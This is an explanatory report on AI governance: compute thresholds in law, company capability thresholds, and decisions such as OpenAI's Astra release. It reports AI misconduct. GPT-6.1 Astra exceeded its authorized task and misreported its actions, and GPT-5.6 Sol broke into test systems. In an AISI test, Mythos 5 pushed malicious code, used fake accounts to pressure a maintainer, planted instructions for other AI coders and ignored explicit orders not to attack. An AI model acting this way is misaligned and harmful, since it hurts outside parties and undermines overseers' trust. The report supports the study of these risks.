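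The other method starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. Together they do 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the same training run takes about 65 days. A regulator who knows the size of the data center and the length of the run can estimate the total compute and compare it with the developer's figure. This can expose a false declaration, but not an undeclared training run. To detect undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

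### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Line | Status | Main effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents; large companies must also publish and follow a safety policy |
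| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a registration requirement for large companies |
| US federal order | None based on compute | Voluntary | None |

Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the EU treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

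The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* (text as of July 2026). The rule covers future crossings because developers plan training well ahead and reserve computing power in advance, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The 65-day run above would cross the line on about day 18, but the developer would have known this when it settled the plan, possibly months earlier. Erben and colleagues propose an explicit rule that notice is due when the developer commits resources to the main training run.

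The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in both directions. A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the classification stands if its arguments are too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer can ask for a reassessment of a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The notification procedure does not require a developer to wait for an answer before it releases the model.

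California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. These developers must publish a report on each new model that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if it threatens someone's life. A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments in the report on each model. Developers of this size must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

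The report can appear on the same day as the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the state may therefore learn of the risk assessment only when the release can no longer be reversed. The law does give some force to the developer's own release rules, because a large company that breaks its published policy faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that crosses the compute threshold has duties under the law but does not face this fine.

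The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two thresholds. An earlier version also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train, but the final version follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and large companies will face penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

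New York also has the rule that comes closest to a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. It doesn't have to show that the model is safe, so the condition doesn't depend on a forecast. Illinois has a similar framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

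No federal rule now uses a compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models based on their cyberattack capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

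An official has since said that the detailed framework is complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government still hadn't published it in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing, although the formal rule gives the government no power to block a release. The label is easier to understand because the government forced Anthropic to suspend its models in June, and a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review by the same officials.

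### Capable models below the line

A compute trigger is a crude test for dangerous ability. Crossing the threshold only creates duties and doesn't decide whether a model is permitted, so the test can err by exempting a dangerous model below the threshold or by imposing needless duties on a harmless one above it. Exempting a dangerous model is usually much worse. Suppose the duties cost $5 million per model and would prevent $5 billion of damage from a dangerous one. Under the cost rule, they are worth imposing on any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

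Developers can fall below the compute threshold without trying to avoid it, because better algorithms let them reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed fell by two thirds every year, developers could match a model that took 10^26 FLOP with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. California's law would not cover the new model.

Other techniques save compute more abruptly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much each one saves and proposes ways to close the loopholes. Some of the proposals address Biden's order, which was still in force when the paper was written.

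| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% of the original compute | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original |
| Distillation and other reuse of an existing model | Up to 10 times less training compute | Allow for the saving in the count |
| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | 20% to 76% less | Allow for the saving in the count |
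| Heavy computation at the time of use | About 100 times less, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times more computation in use | Count computation in use |

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher". With the full tenfold saving, a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, could match an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would catch some of these cases, but also many small, weak students of large teachers, which may be why Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting for the saving.

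California and New York have largely closed the fine-tuning loophole for developers who build on their own models. Their laws count all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes toward a model's total compute, with no 15% minimum. But both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. A small company that downloads the weights of a huge model and removes its safeguards therefore appears not to be covered, because somebody else did most of the training.

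Even a compute threshold that counts reinforcement learning gives every operation equal weight, although some add much more ability than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason through problems step by step. The reasoning training behind its large gains probably took less than 10% of the compute that OpenAI had used for the initial training of GPT-4o. Epoch found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for initial training was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. If it stays as productive at larger scale, a developer could use a fraction of the compute to produce a model far more capable than lawmakers had in mind when they set the threshold.

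Developers also use models to write training data for other models, or have a model learn from its own attempts at a task, as game-playing systems do. Much of that computation produces data without changing any weights, so a count limited to weight updates would leave it out. Erben and colleagues recommend including all computation that contributes directly to the released model's weights, with exceptions only under clear criteria. This is a sensible default, although people could dispute what "directly" means.

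Computation at the time of use is the hardest to cover with a training trigger. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each problem. For mathematics and coding, a much larger increase might replace even more training. Regulators can't simply add this computation to the training total, because users choose how much to use after the release. Regulators could set an expected amount, but the attackers who matter most may use far more. The expense gives some protection against criminals, who may run out of money if every answer takes 1,000 times the normal computing power, but much less against governments.

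### Harmless models above the line

The threshold also covers more and more models that nobody needs to worry about. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known above 10^26. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning put the numbers at about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They also forecast the totals for the end of 2028, with ranges they considered 90% likely to contain the true figure.

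| Line | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 2 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would use for training each year. They then divided each year's total among models of different sizes, following the pattern of earlier years, and counted how many models exceeded each threshold. The method assumes that this pattern will last. If developers concentrate more of their compute in a few very large models, or shift it from training models to running them, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than projected.

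From the end of 2024 to April 2025, the number of models above 10^25 rose by about ten. At that pace it would reach about 140 by the end of 2028, well inside the forecast range. This check is rough because the two counts may not have used exactly the same data, and because growth speeds up in the forecast. A better check would need a reliable count for late 2026, which is hard for outsiders to produce. Erben and colleagues found that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer of the new reasoning models to share details of its training methods and compute. The list of systemic-risk models that the EU must publish should eventually help, but it can also include models that the Commission designated for reasons other than compute.

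Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The European threshold did this well at the end of 2024, when about 20 models exceeded it. If Kumar and Manning are right, only 3% to 19% of the models above that threshold at the end of 2028 will be among the top 10 to 20. For California's threshold, the share would be higher, at 7% to 44%. The other models above each threshold will still have to meet the duties unless their developers successfully rebut the classification in Europe or a government raises the threshold.

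A threshold that moves with the largest training run so far would limit the number of models covered. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and estimated that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest run, which they may keep secret. A model could also fall outside the rule because another developer completed a larger training run.

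That points to a disagreement about what the trigger is for. A threshold for learning about new dangers as they first appear should rise with the frontier, but one for controlling a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, should fall as algorithms improve, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous when it is two years behind the best. A single threshold cannot serve both aims. California's legislature chose to track the frontier, and it acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might come to pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

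### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Critics made most of these objections early. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to reduce risk. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* added that a threshold rewards developers for using less compute to avoid scrutiny. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure.

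Hooker's objection would be decisive against a rule that banned all models above a certain size. It has less force against one that requires their developers to run tests and publish the results, because the tests can correct the crude first guess based on size. A harmless model above the threshold will probably get good results, and the testing will cost its developer some money. The tests can't correct that guess for models below the threshold, however, so a dangerous one may never be tested.

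The largest companies probably have little incentive to stay below the compute threshold. A report and a safety policy cost little compared with a frontier training run, and these companies would lose far more by training a worse model. A smaller developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a stronger reason to trim it. If lawmakers ever used the same threshold for a rule that could block a release, every developer would have a stronger incentive to stay below it, and loopholes would matter much more.

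The European design handles errors best because it combines a simple compute threshold with a way to correct individual cases. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops. In California and New York, the law doesn't cover a capable model trained with just under 10^26 operations, whoever built it, and officials have no power to designate it. However, the Commission can designate a model below its own threshold only if somebody notices it, and the compute rule doesn't require the developer to report it.

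The federal order tests for the dangerous ability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. This addresses efficient algorithms and distillation, which let a model gain the ability with less compute. But it gives up much of what made compute attractive, because nobody can run the test before a model exists and outsiders can't check a classified result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government defines the covered models too narrowly.

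By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's compute-based definition of a frontier model. By law, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a rule covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, so the department may well recommend keeping it even as compute predicts less well what models can do. The legislature would have to vote on any change.

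## Capability thresholds at AI companies

Laws based on training compute require developers to look for dangers in their models, but mostly let them decide how to respond. The companies' own policies set out responses using capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous. If tests suggest that a model has one of these abilities, the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a delay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar steps to determine whether a model has reached a threshold, but differ much more in what they have promised to do if it has.

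### One decision from start to finish

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before building a model that might help people make biological weapons, staff write down who might cause the harm and how. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible route to the harm, staff must be able to measure the model's ability to enable it, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion did not meet the conditions, so OpenAI deals with it through usage rules and investigations instead.

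Staff then write the threshold. For biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

Help counts toward the High level only if it goes beyond what the novice could get from the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small gains add up. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it, the gain since 2021 is ten points after five models. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor would measure a gain of just two points each time.

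Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because refusals would hide what it can do, and they give it the best available supporting software. OpenAI's biology questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, and include how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. Automated tests come first because staff can repeat them cheaply for every model. If the results are unclear, the company can pay for slower work, such as attempts by human experts or studies in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

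The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence. The group weighs everything it knows, including how good the tests were, so no score alone determines its decision. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report that lists the safeguards against each way the model could lead to harm and assesses the remaining risk. For malicious users, staff can argue that the model will not give the dangerous help, that monitors will catch the users in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

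The group then recommends release, further testing or different conditions, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so the leaders can decide without it. The leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. This is largely fair. Staff must set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the policy leaves the figure to them, so readers can't tell whether stopping 90% or 99.9% of serious attempts by criminals would be good enough. If there were 10,000 such attempts a year, the first would let 1,000 through and the second would let 10 through.

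### Warning scores

A model can become dangerous between rounds of tests, so companies usually set a warning score below the score that would indicate danger.

Suppose a score of 80 on some test corresponds to the dangerous ability. Suppose also that models gain up to 15 points between rounds of testing, and that testers miss up to 5 points of ability that a determined attacker would find. The warning score should then be 80 − 15 − 5 = 60. A model that scores 59 today may really be at 64, and could reach 79 before the next round. A company that waited for a measured score of 80 might act months late. The lower warning score will produce more false alarms, but a false alarm only makes the company prepare safeguards earlier than necessary.

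Google DeepMind uses warning scores called alert thresholds, set low enough that they should flag a model before it can reach a dangerous level of capability between tests. In 2025 its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattack but had not reached the dangerous level. The company said a revised version might reach that level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

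OpenAI's "indicative thresholds" are scores, fixed in advance, at which a model *may* already have crossed a capability threshold. This warning comes later than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI partly offsets the delay by starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross the threshold, even without a formal finding.

Anthropic's early policy measured the distance to danger in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It tested models at every fourfold increase and aimed to detect danger while it was still a sixfold increase away. A model that passed would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) short of danger when the next test came due. Anthropic gave this up in 2024. Its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, so staff had been relying on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic, 2026). Every warning score has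 this problem, because someone has to forecast how fast the ability will grow, and if the forecast is too low, the warning will come too late.

### When the company can't rule it out

Even a good test often leaves a company unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For some decisions, the company therefore follows a stricter rule and adds safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

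Under the cost rule, a partial response to an uncertain finding can be sensible. Safeguards are worth adding if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is greater than their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion, the company should add them at any probability above 2%. A complete halt that costs $500 million and prevents the same loss makes sense only above 50%. At a probability of 30%, the company should therefore add the safeguards but not halt. This result depends on the assumption that the safeguards work as well as the halt.

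The rule also gives companies a better incentive to test. A company that has to act only when danger is proven benefits from weak tests, because they rarely prove anything. Under this rule, it must act unless it can rule the danger out, so weak tests cost it money.

Taken literally, though, the rule would apply to almost everything, since even ten failures in ten attempts at an attack are weak evidence that it can't succeed. Someone has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule, and that gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more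 capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report was close to what the threshold would have required, and Anthropic could provide it without settling whether the model had crossed it.

### The three policies compared

OpenAI's published text dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company promised to revise it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

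| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research; a more exploratory approach to models that resist control |
| Training | Gated at Critical | No general gate | No general gate |
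| Internal use | Gated at Critical, and at High for large-scale use of cyber models | Leaders weigh the risks; no fixed condition | Gated for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |
| Release | Gated at High and above | Leaders weigh the risks against the benefits; no fixed condition | Gated once a model reaches a threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
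| Is a pause required? | Yes at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Only in certain situations involving competitors | Release must wait for approval; no general duty to stop training |

OpenAI's framework has the firmest requirement to halt development. At the High level, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and security controls must be in place during development. In the self-improvement category, however, a High model triggers the security controls but no specific safeguards on release. At the Critical level, safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards and security would be. The framework does not set that standard, and its detailed examples cover only the High level.

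Anthropic's policy instead separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, it recommends that if a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of catastrophe, its developer should make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights would make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards if other developers do not. In its first policy, it did promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

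Anthropic now promises mostly to explain its decisions. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. Anthropic doesn't have to issue a new report with each release, but it must provide an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable public model. For the riskiest internal models, it has 30 days after identifying them to provide one, so the analysis may come after internal use has begun and too late to prevent harm in the first month.

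The policy also has no threshold for cyberattack capabilities. If Anthropic had built Astra, the ability that made OpenAI pause would not by itself have crossed any threshold in version 3.4. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy does not require it.

At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a threshold needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the same kind of review also covers large-scale internal use. The review can block a release, but, as at OpenAI, the company itself judges what is adequate.

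All three companies watch for AI that speeds up its own development, and this is the hardest threshold to use as a gate. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. In both cases, waiting to observe the speed-up would mean acting after months of the process that the threshold is meant to guard against. The policies therefore allow for earlier signs. OpenAI also counts an AI researcher of superhuman ability, and Anthropic counts an expected doubling or models that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost.

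Anthropic changed this threshold again in July. Under the new version, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much, because the overall rate of progress would stay the same. The company reasons that a steady trend would then probably continue. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway progress, but a model that is very capable at AI research could stay below it because chips were scarce.

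### Claude Opus 4

The first major release under the stricter rule was Claude Opus 4, on May 22, 2025. Anthropic had a threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model was over the threshold, but announced that it could no longer clearly rule out that possibility, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under the previous standard.

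Security measures made the model's weights harder to steal, and safeguards on use made it harder to get help with weapons. Anthropic had outlined the safeguards on use in October 2024. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen requests and answers, would block dangerous exchanges as they happened. Other systems would look for misuse afterward, and staff would quickly fix weaknesses exposed by new jailbreaks. Vetted users with a good reason could get looser controls. Because Anthropic had prepared for seven months, it could apply the protections while unsure whether the model needed them, without delaying the model's release.

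The decision still meant using more computing power and wrongly blocking some requests. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an experimental version of the classifiers needed 23.7% more computing power and blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, or 3,800 per million. A later version protected Opus 4, so its figures may have differed.

Almost all of this was reversible. Anthropic hosted the model and said that it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Releasing the model without protections would have been harder to correct if it turned out to be above the threshold. Anthropic could have added classifiers a month later, but it could not have taken back instructions the model had already given or recovered stolen weights. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections.

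### Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra was harder because the company had not finished preparing for it. The decision also followed a separate pause in July, when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for doing well. Astra was not involved in the incident, and that pause responded to harm that had already happened, not to a forecast.

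On August 6, after several days of tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It announced this the next day, first to Axios. OpenAI now required isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks, and monitored all its work with software tools. Activities that did not yet meet the new standards had to stop, while others continued. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs were still paused, and that safety research was moving to the new environments first.

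The monitors apply their own version of the "cannot rule out" rule. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff at once. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Pausing is a sensible default because staff can easily restart a job but can't easily retrieve stolen data.

Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another exercise, it combined several flaws in a well-protected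 operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. The ExploitBench score alone could not establish whether Astra had reached the threshold, but the new attacks were close to what the threshold describes.

OpenAI had also held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the large frontier run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra was at the Critical level and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

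Because of this sequence, the policy's strictest rule had little effect. While OpenAI merely could not rule out the Critical level, it had made no finding that clearly required a complete halt. When it made that finding public, it also announced that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI added protections during the uncertain period, which fits its rule that models forecast to reach Critical need extra safeguards. But in the 2025 framework, OpenAI also said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Instead, it worked out the necessary standards while the model was waiting for release, then judged for itself that the model met them.

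The release came 27 days after the August 7 announcement. OpenAI had not previously given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time the new safeguards added. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which overstates it. If half of a cluster's computing power went to activity that needed monitoring, the monitoring would use about another 10% of the cluster's computing power.

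Many defenders also had to wait for the most advanced cyber abilities, because OpenAI at first limited these abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI could easily lift that restriction and resume the paused training runs. It could also narrow access again after the release, because it hosts the model. It could not recover the lost research time or recall an attack program that a user had already obtained from Astra.

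### GPT-6.1 Astra

Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting shortcuts in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what people wanted.

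Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and was supposed to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together because a model that exceeds its instructions is harder to catch if it also misreports its actions. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

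OpenAI's framework has no separate threshold for deception. Staff consider a model's conduct when they assess the safeguards, which must protect against a misaligned model as well as malicious users. They can argue that the model has good values, that it follows instructions, that monitors would stop it, or that it lacks the access to do harm. One strong argument may be enough for each danger. The framework might therefore have allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra and rely on its monitors. OpenAI shelved the model instead, which was consistent with the warning it had given at the beginning of September that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable.

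OpenAI had a new reason for caution, having disclosed on September 25 that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case the agents found keys to government data, and in another they reposted public information elsewhere without being told to. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Neither that pause nor the decision three days later required anyone to show that a model had gained a new dangerous ability.

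Comparing a new model with the previous one is practical because testers can run both on the same tasks and do not have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. But a company that accepts each model if it is only slightly worse than the last could end up with a model much worse than the first. A more capable model may also need to behave better than its predecessor to be equally safe, because each lapse can do more damage.

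When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, users kept the existing Astra but lost whatever the new model would have done better. OpenAI could retrain the model and test it again, so the decision was reversible, apart from the lost time and work. A release would have been partly reversible too, but OpenAI could not have undone actions the model had already taken on users' computers.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI's written rules support his concern. The chief executive can approve a release against the safety group's advice. The board can reverse that approval, but the policy does not require the board to review it before the model is released.

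## How accurate forecasts of dangerous AI capability have been

OpenAI relied on forecasts when it released Astra and shelved Astra's planned successor. Medical researchers have measured error rates for some kinds of prognosis, but nobody knows how often forecasts of dangerous AI capability are wrong.

The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to judge, mainly because they rarely end in an event that anyone can check. A prediction that a patient will die within six months can be checked six months later, but a finding that a model could help a novice make a weapon may never be tested, either because no novice tries or because safeguards stop the ones who do. Companies also tend to state their findings in words, without a probability that could be compared with how often the predicted outcome occurs. There have also been few cases. If developers had cleared 20 models as below some threshold,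 and all 20 clearances were correct, the true rate of mistaken clearances could still be as high as 14%. Even a long record would soon be out of date, because AI models and the tests for them change within months, while doctors see the same cancers for decades.

There is partial evidence, though, about three forecasts that go into a release decision: what the model can do now, what people will manage to do with it, and what the next model will be able to do.

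### What a model can do now

A test result becomes a forecast when a company uses it to predict what a model will do outside the test. The prediction will be too low if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, which is called weak elicitation. They may have given the model poor tools, too little time or clumsy instructions, and a patient criminal may get more out of it. Weak elicitation therefore leads to mistaken permissions. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was trying to avoid it by testing models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*.

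Contamination, by contrast, usually makes a model look more capable than it is. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data. The score then partly measures memory. A model that has memorized 40% of the answers and can solve half of the other questions will score 70%, although its true ability is 50%. OpenAI worried that contamination might have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

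Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it also can't be used to set a warning score, because it no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have reached that point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary.

The hardest error to correct arises when a model recognizes that it is being tested. AISI learned a good deal about this after one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's cyberattack tests at the time, but no longer is. *Alignment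 Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. In its written reasoning, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

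AISI was trying to measure skill when it accidentally found a tendency that earlier assessments had underrated. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Both are small changes on a verbal scale, but they publicly correct forecasts that had been too favorable.

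AISI then recreated the incident in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

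Anyone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking it questions would probably have judged it safe. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The finding depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since a simpler one about whether the maintainer was real produced a clear gap between answers and behavior in only three models.

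Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
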